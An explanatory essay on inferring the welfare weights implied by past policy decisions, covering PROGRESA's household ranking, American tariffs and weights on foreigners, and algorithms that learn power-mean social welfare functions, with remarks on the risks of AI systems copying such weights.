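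### Gaining more and counting for more

Households with an indigenous head scored well above otherwise similar households. This could mean that the programme favoured them, or only that they benefited more from the money.

Suppose an office always serves group P before group Q. If a payment brings each group ten units of wellbeing, the order implies that the office gives P more weight. If it brings P twenty units and Q ten, an office that weighted the groups equally would also serve P first, and so would one that counted a unit for P as only 60 per cent of a unit for Q. The same order could therefore come from an office that favours P, favours neither group, or is biased against P. Conversely, VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), by the same three economists, points out that a policy that looks neutral may involve a strong preference if it gives equal priority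 to groups that benefit very unequally.

An analyst who has only the order cannot tell these cases apart. The missing information is how much each household gains.

### From a village trial to a set of weights

PROGRESA's effects on households can be estimated unusually well because the government introduced the programme in stages and chose the order at random. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 started in the summer of 1998 and the other 186 waited until 2000. The two groups looked similar beforehand, so later differences between their households are very probably effects of the programme.

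Björkegren and colleagues used surveys from October 1998 and November 1999 to study consumption per person, sick days per child aged five or under, and missed school days per child aged six to sixteen. They kept only the 7,767 households with at least one child in each age group. They used the logarithm of consumption, so a ten per cent rise counts as the same gain for a poorer family as for a richer one.

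Nobody can observe the same household both with and without the programme, so the first step is to use each household's characteristics to predict its *treatment effect*, the difference the programme makes to it. Björkegren and colleagues fitted a regression that lets the effect vary with the household's income, with the age, sex, schooling, occupation and indigenous status of its head, and with the number of members in each age and sex group. For example, one coefficient measures how much more an indigenous household gained than a similar non-indigenous household. On average, the programme raised the logarithm of consumption by 0.149, or about 16 per cent, and reduced sick days by 0.165 per child. It hardly changed school attendance. Most predicted effects on log consumption lay between −0.1 and 0.4, and they were larger for indigenous households.

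The second step writes the welfare gain from treating household i as

S_i = w(x_i) · (b1·Δ1 + b2·Δ2 + b3·Δ3 + a)

Here Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 are the predicted effects on the household's consumption, missed schooling and sickness, and each b is the value the policy places on one unit of the corresponding effect. The term a is the value of making the payment at all, regardless of its measured effects. The welfare weight w depends on the household's income and size, and on the age, schooling and indigenous status of its head. Since only relative values matter, Björkegren and colleagues set a to one. They also made w a product with one factor for each of these characteristics, so the logarithm of w is the sum of the factors' logarithms. A characteristic with a log weight of zero does not affect how much a household's gains count.

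To find the weights, they fitted this formula to the order of the households with a *ranked logit*, an extension of the choice model that McFadden used on freeway routes. The model treats the order as a long series of choices. The officials in effect picked the first household from all of them, then the second from those that remained, and so on down to the last. The probability that household i comes next is

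P(i is next) = exp(S_i) / Σ exp(S_k), summing over all households not yet placed

As in the freeway study, the estimates of w and b are the values that make the actual order most probable. To get margins of error, Björkegren and colleagues randomly reweighted the households many times and repeated both steps each time, so the margins for the weights include uncertainty about the gains.

Comparing households also requires that each cost the government the same amount. This was nearly true in this sample, where 99 per cent received between 725 and 750 pesos. Families in the programme also shared some of the benefit with neighbours outside it, which is harder to account for. This would distort the weights if some kinds of family shared more than others, and the trial can only show the average amount of sharing.

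### Keeping gains and weights apart

The second step can fail even with good estimates of the gains. If the analyst lets the welfare weight depend on every characteristic that predicts how much a household gains, any two households with different gains may also have different weights. The policy could then be ignoring gains and simply giving some kinds of household more weight, or it could be valuing gains and using quite different weights. Both explanations would fit the order equally well, and more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

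Björkegren and colleagues get round this with an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some characteristic changes how much people gain but not how much weight the policy gives them. They use details of family composition, such as the number of men aged 55 or over and the number of women aged 20 to 34, which help to predict the gains but seem unlikely to have affected how much officials cared about a family. The analyst can then compare families that are assumed to have the same weight but gain different amounts. If the family that gains more tends to rank higher, the analyst can infer how much value the policy places on the gain.

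Once that value is known, one can calculate how far indigenous households should have risen in the order because of their larger gains alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra 0.1 of log consumption moves a household up ten places, and that indigenous households gain 0.15 more than similar households. Their larger gains then account for fifteen places, so if they actually rank twelve places higher, the weight on them must be lower than on others. But if an extra 0.1 moves a household up only four places, the gains account for six places, and the same twelve-place difference means the weight on them is higher. The answer about indigenous households therefore depends on a value estimated from different comparisons, between families with more or fewer young women or older men.

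Björkegren and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. A policy may be meant to help the neediest families, while the recorded characteristics capture need only in part. If needier families also spend more of the grant on food, an analyst may wrongly conclude that the policy gives weight to food consumption. The risk seems considerable in PROGRESA's case. Officials designed the score to predict poverty, partly from family structure, and they could not have ranked households by measured treatment effects because the programme had not started. Families of a certain composition may have ranked high because they were often poor. If those families also happened to gain more, the model would overstate the weight the policy gave to gains.

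Björkegren and colleagues tried different sets of characteristics in the weights, and almost all the results stayed qualitatively the same. This makes it less likely that one odd choice of variables produced the results, but it does not rule out a direct effect of family composition on the score.

### The implied weights

The first column below comes from fitting the model to the order without information about gains. The second gives the log weights after accounting for the gains.

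| Characteristic | Effect on priority, ignoring gains | Implied log weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head | 0.606 | −0.174 | −0.225 to −0.042 |
| Log of income | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.234 to −0.138 |
| Each household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.082 to 0.118 |
| Each year of head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.021 to −0.010 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.944 to −0.502 |

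The two columns are similar for most characteristics. The programme gave priority to poorer, larger and less educated households, and differences in gains explain only a small part of this. The implied weight is just under 2 per cent lower for a household with 10 per cent more income, about 11 per cent higher for one with an additional member, and about half as large for one whose head finished middle school.

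Indigenous households ranked about 60 log points higher than similar households, but their implied log weight is negative (−0.17), so a gain to them counted for about 84 per cent of the same gain to someone else (interval 80 to 96 per cent).

A household with a lower weight can still rank higher if it gains more from the programme. Suppose two households differ only in indigenous status, and the programme raises log consumption by 0.25 in the indigenous household and by 0.10 in the other, with no effect on health or schooling. The estimated value of one unit of log consumption is 6.07, where the payment itself is worth 1. Treating the non-indigenous household is then worth 1 + 6.07 × 0.10, or 1.61. Treating the indigenous household is worth 1 + 6.07 × 0.25, or 2.52, which its lower weight reduces to 2.12. The indigenous household still ranks first, but by less than it would if both households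 counted equally.

Björkegren and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the policy weighed every household's gains equally (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻³¹). This p-value is calculated assuming the model is correct, so it does not reflect uncertainty about assumptions such as the exclusion restriction.

They also rejected the hypothesis that the policy valued outcomes as the families did. A family that receives cash spends it on whatever it values most, so the last peso it spends on food is worth as much to it as the last peso it saves. If officials shared the family's priorities, they would count the benefit of the extra money once, in the term a, and would have no further reason to care how the family divided it. The value of 6.07 on consumption (interval 4.04 to 7.19) implies that the policy ranked households higher if they consumed more of the money, beyond what that consumption was worth to them. Economists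 call this paternalism. VoxDev suggests that the programme's designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children. But this result depends directly on comparisons between families of different composition, so it would be among the first to become unreliable if composition had its own effect on the score.

By these estimates, about 55 per cent of the programme's implied value came from making the payment and about 45 per cent from higher consumption. Less than one per cent came from health and schooling, although official documents listed both as aims. These last two estimates are too imprecise to show that officials were indifferent to health and schooling. The programme also barely changed school attendance on average, so schooling could not have added much value however highly officials rated it.

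### How firm the result on indigenous households is

Björkegren and colleagues got similar results when they estimated the gains with a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding groups of households with different treatment effects, and when they corrected for errors in the estimated gains. Poorer, larger and less educated households had higher weights under a range of specifications.

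The negative weight on indigenous households is less robust. It becomes positive when consumption enters the model in pesos instead of as a logarithm, though it is still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. It also becomes positive when the analysis uses only the list of who was eligible instead of the full order, though the interval then nearly includes zero. In a third check, Björkegren and colleagues drop the exclusion restriction and assume that the policy gives a single outcome the same value as the payment itself, which makes consumption worth far less than the 6.07 they had estimated. The weight on indigenous households again turns positive, though in most cases it is smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. For the two households compared above, a value of 1 on consumption would make treating them worth 1.25 and 1.10, a gap too small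 to explain much of the difference in priority.

Switching from logarithms to pesos matters because weights on money differ from weights on wellbeing, as with income taxes. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the weight on a peso equals the weight on wellbeing divided by the family's consumption. If a family's wellbeing counts for 84 per cent as much as other families' and it consumes 20 per cent less, its relative weight per peso is 0.84/0.80, or 1.05. So a policy could give less weight to indigenous families' wellbeing than to other families' but more weight to each peso they receive.

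The same economists, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, have also published opposite answers. In the conference version of the study, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (2021), they reported that the programme implied a higher weight on indigenous households, but in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) they reported a lower weight.

| Version | Consumption measured in | Gains estimated by | Households | Weight on indigenous households |
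|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pesos | Causal forest | 13,438 | Higher (0.116 added to a base of 1; standard error 0.099) |
| 2022 | Logarithms | Causal forest | 6,642 | 11.7 per cent lower |
| 2025 | Logarithms | Linear regression | 7,767 | About 16 per cent lower |

The 2021 estimate was not statistically different from zero, so the contradiction is less stark than the abstracts suggest. According to the 2022 abstract, indigenous households "were in fact assigned a lower welfare weight". In the 2025 abstract, the claim is more cautious: the programme did not assign them a higher weight.

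Much of the change comes from the estimated gains. In the 2021 version, indigenous status had no importance in the causal forest's predictions of who benefited, and according to the text, indigenous households gained less than others. With smaller gains, they could rank high only if they had a high weight. But a linear regression in the same version's appendix estimated that indigenous households gained about 24 pesos more per person each month, with a standard error of 11. The 2022 version used the logarithm of consumption and included only households with both younger and older children. In that version, indigenous status was the most important predictor of consumption gains.

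The estimated value of those gains also changed. In 2021, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that 98 per cent of the welfare gain from treating a typical household came from the payment itself, regardless of its effects. Differences in gains could therefore explain almost none of the ranking of households, so the implied weights had to follow that ranking. In 2025 they put the payment's share at about 55 per cent.

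Other things changed at the same time. The 2021 weights were sums instead of products, and they depended on the numbers of adults and children but not on the age or schooling of the household head. Only the 2025 version states the exclusion restriction as a requirement. Nobody has published a comparison that makes these changes one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The change in how consumption is measured probably explains much of the difference, since switching the 2025 model back to pesos is enough to restore a positive weight.

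There is fairly good evidence that the ranking overstates how much PROGRESA favoured indigenous households. Their 60-point advantage is not proof of ethnic favouritism, because they also benefited more from the money. The evidence that the programme counted their gains for less is much weaker. An AI system trained on the 2021 estimates would have given indigenous families extra weight, and one trained on the later estimates would have reduced their weight, although the officials' decisions were the same.

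### A new score and a survey of residents

In 2003 the Mexican government expanded the programme and changed the poverty score to give more priority to older and smaller households. Björkegren and colleagues applied their method to the new score and found an implied log weight of 0.062 on indigenous households, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.196. The implied preference for low-income households fell by more than half, with the weight on log income going from −0.190 to −0.072, and the penalty for schooling shrank from −0.727 to −0.416.

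In all three versions of the study, the estimated weight on indigenous households is higher under the 2003 score than under the original one, although the 2021 version's standard errors were too large for it to add much evidence. The change in the weight should still be more stable than its level, because an error in the estimated gains affects the weights under both scores. In the case of the Dutch party programmes, there was a similar reason to trust changes to a policy more than the policy as a whole.

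Officials designed the 2003 score, and Björkegren and colleagues also wanted the public's view, so in 2023 they asked 429 Mexican residents to choose between payments to different households. A question from an earlier survey, which appears in the 2022 version, shows how such answers become weights. Respondents chose between 600 pesos per person for a household headed by a man and an amount that rose in steps from 75 to 2,700 pesos for a household of the same income and size headed by a woman. Someone who switched to the woman's household at 450 pesos would value a peso for it a third more than a peso for the man's, since 600/450 is 1.33.

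The residents shared some of the policy's priorities. They gave less weight to households with an educated head (−0.065) and probably to those with higher incomes (−0.071, with a wide interval that includes zero), though the weight on schooling was far smaller than the score implied. They valued children's health more than they expected parents to, and their answers to separate questions about trusting parents' decisions showed support for some paternalism. They differed from the original score on indigenous households, giving them a slightly higher weight (0.065).

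This last figure is small. It is almost exactly what an analyst using the earlier survey's price list would record for someone who switched between 525 and 600 pesos, the last step before the two amounts were equal. If the 2023 survey used the same steps, the typical resident merely preferred the indigenous household when both would get the same amount. The earlier survey, with 315 respondents, did not find even that preference, as its estimate for indigenous households was slightly negative and well within the margin of error. Its respondents also came from an online panel of computer users, who probably have little in common with the poor villagers PROGRESA served in 1998.

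### Auditing values instead of copying them

Björkegren and colleagues propose a *value audit*, in which an analyst infers the weights that a policy implies and compares them with the values that officials or the public say they hold. If the two differ, the policy can be redesigned. The researchers do not propose that anyone adopt the inferred weights. VoxDev presents the PROGRESA results as a value audit in a short table, which classifies the policy as paternalistic but not egalitarian. Officials could audit a rule before adopting it, provided a pilot has shown whom it helps. Groups outside government could also run audits, without officials' permission. VoxDev gives the example of a local charity that audits a proposed vaccine distribution plan and takes the results to a public hearing.

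For the redesign, Björkegren and colleagues ran the method in reverse. They started from several sets of values and worked out the ranking that followed from each, keeping the number of households in the programme the same. With equal weights on all households, the priority for indigenous households would rise from 0.606 to 1.987, because of how much they gain, and average consumption would be about 1.6 per cent higher. With the residents' stated values, that priority would rise to 2.289. Average consumption would be about 1.4 per cent higher, and children would have slightly fewer missed school days and sick days than under the actual score.

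Some of the rankings would probably surprise the people whose values produced them. If the government cared only about school attendance, it should have put smaller and richer families first, which would have cut missed days from 0.169 to 0.146 per child each month. An education minister who saw that result might well give up the principle. An audit allows people to reconsider in this way because it shows them the weights and their consequences while they can still change either.

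A developer who built the implied weights from 1999 into a system for distributing aid would have it count a gain to an indigenous family as 84 per cent of the same gain to another family. Officials may not have intended this. In 1997 they had no measurements of how much different families would benefit, and if they did not expect indigenous families to gain so much more, the lower weight reflects their ignorance of the effects rather than their values. Björkegren and colleagues expect that policymakers might want to change the policy after seeing such a result, and they describe the method as a tool for "course correction". An audit lets policymakers decide whether to make that correction, while a system that copied the weights would repeat any mistake in every later decision.

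An audit can detect bias only in characteristics that the analyst includes in the weights. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy: if the analyst leaves out race, the bias shows up as a preference for an income level that is correlated with race. They therefore advise including characteristics that officials should not use as well as those they should. An audit also needs a source of values other than the policy itself. In Mexico, that source was a survey of a few hundred people, whose view of indigenous households rested on a narrow margin. A government that redesigned its programme to match the respondents' values would be relying on the survey about as heavily as a developer who copied the old weights would be relying on the officials of 1997.

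## What tariffs imply about the weight on different workers and on foreigners

A tariff, which is a tax on imported goods, moves money between people through prices, less openly than income taxes and cash transfers do. If the United States taxes foreign shirts, shirt prices rise and American garment makers earn more at buyers' expense. Buyers usually lose more than garment makers and the treasury gain combined, so a government that keeps the tariff seems to value a dollar for garment makers more than a dollar for other people. Tariffs also affect people abroad, so economists can use them to infer how much weight governments give foreigners' interests.

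### From a tariff to a weight

Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, apply the inverse-optimum method to American tariffs in 2017. They start with what a country loses by keeping out one more unit of a good. Suppose a shirt costs $10 on the world market and the tariff is $2. The last shirt imported is worth $12 to its American buyer, but the country pays foreigners only $10 for it, so the country loses $2 by keeping it out. Suppose keeping it out also shifts $4 of real income from other Americans to garment workers, because it slightly raises the price of every shirt sold. The government then gives up $2 to move $4. If the tariff is the best one available, a dollar must be worth 50 cents more to the government when a garment worker has it.

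The general formula is

t(g) = −Σ β(n) · ∂[ω(n) − ω̄]/∂m(g) + other motives, summing over all residents n

Here t(g) is the tariff on good g, m(g) is the quantity imported, ω(n) is the real income of person n, and ω̄ is average real income. The derivative measures how much one more unit of imports changes person n's income compared with the average. The minus sign is there because people who lose from imports gain from a tariff. The welfare weight β(n) applies to dollars and averages one, like the weight g in the income tax studies.

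The other motives are to get better prices in trade with the rest of the world, which a large country can do with tariffs, and to discourage imports that cause harm, such as pollution. Adão and colleagues control for the first motive and assume that the second is unrelated to who gains from protection. They also assume that no change in tariffs could make some Americans better off without making others worse off. This doesn't require officials to be trying to maximise welfare, since it is also true in the leading models of selfish politicians. The weights therefore describe whom the political process favours, for whatever reason. As with income taxes, the inference also requires that officials agreed with the economists about what the policy does.

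Because there are thousands of tariffs, Adão and colleagues can treat the formula as a regression. If tariffs tend to be higher on the goods whose import hurts metalworkers most, metalworkers get a high weight. The data cover 71,689 combinations of a product and a country of origin. The weights vary by industry (21 that trade internationally, plus services) and by where people live (the fifty states and Washington, DC).

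Nobody can directly measure how each of these imports affects each group's income, so Adão and colleagues calculated the effects with a model of the American economy that follows trade and supply chains between states and industries. They tested the model on the trade war with China in 2018 and 2019. The predicted changes in earnings were statistically indistinguishable from the actual ones, but the estimate of the actual changes was so imprecise that the test could have missed large errors.

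In this model, "earnings" means all the value an industry adds to its inputs, including profits as well as wages. A high weight on people in the apparel industry is therefore partly a weight on the owners of apparel firms. An AI system meant to share the government's concern for garment workers could end up favouring their employers.

### The favoured industries

Redistribution between industries and states accounts for about 32 per cent of the variation in American tariffs. Nearly all of this (29 points) comes from differences between industries. The apparel, motor vehicle and metal industries, which employ only 0.7 per cent of American workers, have the highest weights, averaging 138 per cent above the population's. The tariffs therefore imply that giving $1 to someone in these industries is worth as much as giving $2.38 to a randomly chosen American. Apparel has by far the highest tariffs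 and by far the highest weight.

States matter much less. A dollar for someone in the most favoured state counts as much as $1.20 for someone in the least favoured.

Adão and colleagues estimated how much money the tariffs transfer by comparing them with a schedule that has the same average level but no redistributive component. Among workers in industries exposed to trade, someone at the 90th percentile of the gains receives $529 a year from the redistributive component, someone at the 99th receives $2,814, and someone at the 10th loses $624. A 2026 draft of the study changed these amounts by less than 2 per cent, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Which Sectors Have Benefited from Tariffs?* (2026).

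The estimated weights have changed more between versions of the paper than the estimated transfers have. BFI's *Why is Trade Not Free?* (2023), a brief on the first draft from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, listed apparel, textiles and metals as the favoured industries and put their weight 450 per cent above the average. That excess is more than three times the later estimate. In the brief, Idaho was the most favoured state, but its weight was only 8 per cent above that of West Virginia, the least favoured. By 2025 the three most favoured states were Florida, Vermont and Wyoming.

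One robustness check also changes the estimated size of the weights. Tariffs influence how much a country imports, which in turn influences how strongly further imports affect incomes, so the regression could partly reflect reverse causation. Adão and colleagues therefore recalculated the income effects for an imaginary economy without tariffs and used the result as an *instrument*, a variable that isolates causation in the intended direction. The new weights were closely correlated with the original ones (0.88), but their standard deviation across industries fell from 0.74 to 0.33. The evidence is therefore fairly good on which industries the tariffs favour but weak on how much they favour them.

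Ossa and Redding note that the average American tariff had fallen below 2 per cent by the mid-2010s, then rose sharply from 2018. To justify testing their model on the trade war, Adão and colleagues argue that the new tariffs came from a change in policymakers' welfare weights, not in the economy. If they are right, the welfare weights an AI system learned from the 2017 tariffs would have been out of date within a year.

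### Lobbying as an explanation

The best-known economic account of tariffs does not involve a judgement about whose income deserves more weight. In the model of Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, industries with a lobby bid for protection by offering campaign contributions. Politicians care about the contributions and also about voters' welfare. Let a stand for the value they place on a dollar of general welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. The model then implies that

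weight on people in organised industries / weight on everyone else = (a + 1)/a

If politicians value the two kinds of dollar equally, a is 1 and people in organised industries count double. If a is 100, they count only 1 per cent more.

Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, tested the model on American trade protection in 1983. The pattern of protection fitted the model's basic predictions, but they estimated that the government valued welfare 50 to 88 times as much as contributions, which they called surprisingly high. The formula then implies that people in organised industries counted only 1 or 2 per cent more than others.

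Adão and colleagues got a very different figure by comparing their weights with records of lobbying on trade between 2000 and 2016. Five industries spent unusually large amounts per worker: apparel, chemicals, electronics, oil and coal products, and primary metals. The weights for these industries were on average 91 per cent higher than those for other industries, which implies that *a* is about 1.1. Goldberg and Maggi's estimate is at least 45 times as large. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since they cover different years and infer the government's priorities in different ways, but together they leave it very uncertain how much influence money has over trade policy.

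The lobbying records explain about a fifth of the variation in the weights. Adão and colleagues also tested a rival theory, that presidents use tariffs to win over voters in closely contested states, and found no significant effect. The lobbying result is suggestive, but it rests on comparing five industries with the rest, and motor vehicles, which are not among the five, have the second-highest weight. It is also puzzling that, by the 2023 brief's estimates, the industries that lobbied most gained almost $5,000 per worker each year but spent less than $100 per worker on lobbying. If so little spending were enough to win that much protection, other industries would presumably have lobbied for much more of it.

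A government that cares more about metalworkers and one that is paid to act as if it did would set the same tariffs, so an analyst looking only at tariffs would infer the same weights for both. Lobbying records help, but an industry that is losing sales to imports has both a strong motive to lobby and a strong claim to sympathy. Adão and colleagues point out that their method is also compatible with what the economist W. M. Corden called a conservative social welfare function, under which governments try to prevent any significant group from suffering a large fall in income. Such a government would protect declining industries even if nobody lobbied for them.

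Better evidence would come from a change in lobbying unrelated to an industry's fortunes, such as a new legal limit on contributions. If tariffs then fell in the industries that had contributed most, money would be the likely explanation. Without such evidence, a developer should treat these as political weights, as with the Dutch parties. An AI system that copied them might be continuing a policy of compassion towards workers in declining industries, or it might be favouring those industries because of their past contributions.

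### How much countries count foreigners

The same four economists have also used tariffs to infer how much governments count people in other countries. A country that imports a lot of something can push down the price foreign sellers receive by buying less of it, and a completely selfish government would set its tariffs to exploit this. Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *A World Trading System For Whom?*, call the tariff such a government would set the opportunistic tariff. In their model of the world economy in 2001, its median is 45 per cent. Actual tariffs were almost always much lower, and the size of the gap is evidence of how much weight the importing country placed on its partners' income.

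In the simplest case, other countries have no tariffs and the importing country gives all foreigners the same weight β, where a dollar for its own residents counts as 1. Its best tariff is then

t = (1 − β) · (opportunistic tariff)

If the opportunistic tariff is 45 per cent, a government that gives foreigners no weight charges all of it, and one that gives them a weight (β) of 0.75 charges about 11 per cent. A government that counts foreigners equally charges nothing, because pushing down the price only moves money from foreigners to residents.

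Adão and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each pair among 28 trading partners, using 435,246 combinations of product, origin and destination. The average was 0.75, so a typical country valued a dollar for a foreigner 25 per cent less than a dollar for a resident. All 756 weights were significantly above zero. The lowest were India's weights on Thailand (0.23) and China (0.24). They repeated the calculation for later years and found that the average had risen to about 0.88 by 2019.

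A 2024 draft of *A World Trading System For Whom?* (Adão, Becko and colleagues) put the discount on foreigners at 19 per cent. A later draft puts their weight at 0.75, a discount of 25 per cent. It uses a different tariff database, twice as many observations and a simpler model. It also replaces an instrumental-variable regression with an ordinary one, but this doesn't explain the larger discount, because both methods give 0.75 in the later draft. The new model may be part of the explanation, since the median opportunistic tariff fell from 55 to 45 per cent. If countries have less to gain by exploiting foreigners, the same low tariffs imply less concern for foreigners.

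For the same reason, the result depends on how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. The average weight rose to 0.86 when Adão and colleagues assumed that switching was harder, which gives importing countries more power over prices, and fell to 0.61 when they assumed it was easier. With extra controls, including one for redistribution within each country, the weight was 0.57. The figure of 25 per cent is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that countries act as though foreigners count for something but less than residents.

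Adão and colleagues call the weights "as-if" altruism because a selfish government may keep its tariffs low for fear of retaliation or because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict it. They show that a selfish country limited to reciprocal tariff changes, in a sense economists use to model WTO rules, would behave as if it counted foreigners equally.

The weights suggest that such incentives matter a good deal. Countries that give high weights to others tend to receive high weights in return, with a correlation of 0.82. Adão and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a country stopped giving foreigners any weight and other countries responded in kind. Every country would lose, with a median loss of 1.9 per cent of real income. A government with no concern for foreigners would therefore have good reason to treat them about as well as these governments did.

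Other things equal, a partner country with a tenth of another's income per person also gets a weight about 0.06 lower. If the weights came from concern for people's wellbeing, one would expect higher weights for poorer countries, since an extra dollar does more for someone who has little. On the logarithmic assumption used for PROGRESA, if a foreigner consumes a tenth as much as a resident, a weight of 0.75 on the foreigner's dollar means a weight of only 0.075 on the foreigner's wellbeing.

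### A resident and a foreigner

Suppose a customs agency uses an AI system to decide which of two delayed shipments to inspect first. Choosing one would spare a local shopkeeper an $800 loss, while choosing the other would spare a foreign supplier a $1,000 loss. If the system gave their interests equal weight, it would help the supplier. The table shows what it would do with the weights from the two drafts.

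| Source of the weight | Weight on foreigners | Value of the supplier's $1,000 | Whom the system helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 tariffs, 2024 draft | 0.81 | $810 | Supplier |
| 2001 tariffs, 2025 draft | 0.75 | $750 | Shopkeeper |
| 2001 tariffs, 2025 draft, easier switching | 0.61 | $610 | Shopkeeper |
| 2019 tariffs, 2025 draft | 0.88 | $880 | Supplier |

A weight of 0.75 means the foreigner has to gain more than $1.33 for every dollar the resident could gain. A system that used India's weight on Thailand would require a Thai supplier to gain more than $4 for each of those dollars.

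There is a reasonable case for letting such a system favour residents. The customs agency acts on behalf of people who pay for it, live under its rules and can vote out the government that runs it, and most people expect public officials to put residents first. If every government looks after its own population, in principle everyone has a government looking after them, and each government knows its own people's needs best. An engineer who set the weight on foreigners to 1 would also overrule elected governments on a question that voters care about.

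The case against giving foreigners less weight is that where people are born is a matter of luck and doesn't affect how much a loss hurts them. The argument that each government should look after its own people also doesn't work for people whose government is too poor or too corrupt to do it. And that argument is mainly about helping. It may justify a government spending its own money on its residents, but it much less clearly justifies making foreigners poorer for the residents' benefit, as an opportunistic tariff does. Many people who accept a strong duty to help compatriots first would also say that the duty not to harm is owed equally to everyone. A single weight on foreigners' interests can't express this distinction, because it treats taking a dollar from a foreigner the same as not giving them one.

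Even someone convinced that governments should favour their residents has little reason to adopt the figure of 0.75. If countries restrain themselves largely because they fear retaliation, the weight measures both how much their partners can hurt them and how much they care about foreigners. The supplier in the customs example can't retaliate, so a system that reproduced the governments' reasoning, and not just their average weight, might give the supplier no weight at all.

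The argument from the duties of public officials also depends on who is using the system. It applies to a customs agency, but a general-purpose chatbot that a company sells in a hundred countries doesn't act for the residents of any one of them. If the company set the chatbot's weights for each user according to the tariffs of that user's country, the chatbot would give the same Thai worker's income a different weight depending on where the user lived. If the company averaged the weights across countries instead, it would still have to decide who counted as a foreigner when a user in one country asked for advice affecting people in another.

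## An algorithm that learns a policy maker's welfare function from past choices

The methods used on taxes, cash transfers and tariffs each fit one kind of policy. They also add up gains, so the analyst has to choose a scale for measuring them. In the PROGRESA study, switching from logarithms to pesos turned a negative weight positive. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) propose a more general method in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, in which the data also determine how much the policy maker minds inequality. They ask whether an algorithm can infer a policy maker's rationale from past decisions, or even imitate it in new ones.

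The motivating example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when American health officials made thousands of decisions about schools, restaurants and masks. Closing schools helped medically vulnerable people and probably did considerable harm to students and parents. If the officials were acting in the public interest and roughly maximising some social welfare function, it should be possible to work out which one.

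### The power mean

An algorithm can't search through every conceivable welfare function, so Pardeshi and colleagues restrict it to one family, the *weighted power mean*. For d people it is

M = (w1·u1^p + w2·u2^p + … + wd·ud^p)^(1/p)

u1 is the first person's utility (the paper's word for wellbeing), which must be positive. The weights w are never negative, and they add up to one. The number p sets how the rule treats inequality. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the rule instead multiplies the utilities together, each raised to the power of its weight.

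The table gives the value of two options for two people with equal weights. One option gives them utilities of 3 and 0.2, and the other gives each of them 1.

| p | What the rule measures | Value of (3, 0.2) | Value of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | The worst-off person's utility | 0.2 | 1 |
| −1 | The harmonic mean | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0 | The product of utilities (Nash welfare) | 0.77 | 1 |
| 1 | The ordinary average | 1.6 | 1 |
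| ∞ | The best-off person's utility | 3 | 1 |

The lower p is, the worse an unequal outcome scores relative to an equal one. When p is above 1, the rule favors inequality. *Optimal Voting* (2026), which uses the same family to compare voting rules, includes infinite p mainly for completeness and describes it as largely representing unfairness.

Pardeshi and colleagues chose this family because it contains the best-known welfare functions and because theorists have derived it from axioms. One axiom is that a welfare function's value should not fall when somebody gains and nobody loses. Another is that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number should not change the ranking of the options.

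### Dislike of inequality or favouritism

Suppose a policy maker faces the two options in the table and picks (1, 1). If the analyst knows that both people have equal weight, they can infer that p is below about 0.285, the value at which the options tie. But a policy maker with p = 1, who doesn't mind inequality at all, would make the same choice if the second person's weight were above 0.714, because the weighted average of 3 and 0.2 would then be less than 1. So the analyst can't tell from this choice alone whether the policy maker dislikes inequality or favours the person who would have been left with 0.2.

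*Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) contains a derivation that makes the overlap exact. In a power mean, the value of a small gain to person i is proportional to

w_i · u_i^(p − 1)

This product is the welfare weight in the same sense as in the earlier cases. One part is fixed, and the other depends on how well off the person is. If p is 0 and the fixed weights are equal, a gain to someone half as well off as another person counts double. If p is 1, it counts double only if the worse-off person's fixed weight is twice the other person's.

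The difference matters once circumstances change. If the poorer group catches up, a policy maker who dislikes inequality will start treating the groups alike, while one who favours that group will go on favouring it. An AI system that learned the wrong explanation would get these new decisions wrong even though it reproduced the old ones perfectly.

A second choice with the roles reversed can settle the question. If the options are (0.2, 3) and (1, 1), the policy maker who dislikes inequality takes (1, 1) again, while the one who favours the second person takes (0.2, 3). Someone who picks (1, 1) both times must have p below 0.285, whatever the weights. But institutions may not face many such reversals, because the same groups tend to risk losing out each time.

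### How many decisions the algorithm needs

Pardeshi and colleagues study two learning tasks. In the first, each example consists of everyone's utilities under some action and the policy maker's score for that action. The task is to find the p and the weights that best fit the scores. Few officials publish such scores, so the second task uses pairwise choices. Each example consists of everyone's utilities under two actions and which action the policy maker preferred, as in the clinic example.

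When the weights are known, only p has to be learned, and the number of choices needed grows as log d. This is because the preference between two options can switch only a limited number of times as p rises. It switches at most once with two equally weighted people but can switch back and forth with more, and Pardeshi and colleagues plot a case with six people in which it switches five times. They prove that it can't switch more than 2d − 1 times, so m comparisons divide the possible values of p into at most (2d − 1)·m + 1 intervals, and the answers to all m comparisons stay the same within each interval.

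With 18 people and nine comparisons, that makes at most 316 patterns of answers. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible patterns, so at least 196 fit no value of p. A family of rules that could match any pattern would explain nothing, since it would fit random answers as well as considered ones. A family's VC dimension is the largest number of comparisons for which it can match every pattern, and learning theorists use it to measure how much data the family requires. Here, doubling the number of people raises the VC dimension by only one or two.

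If the weights are also unknown, there are d − 1 more numbers to find, and the amount of data needed grows as d·log d. When learning from scores, the number of scores needed also grows as d·log d if the weights are unknown, but it doesn't depend on the number of people if the weights are known.

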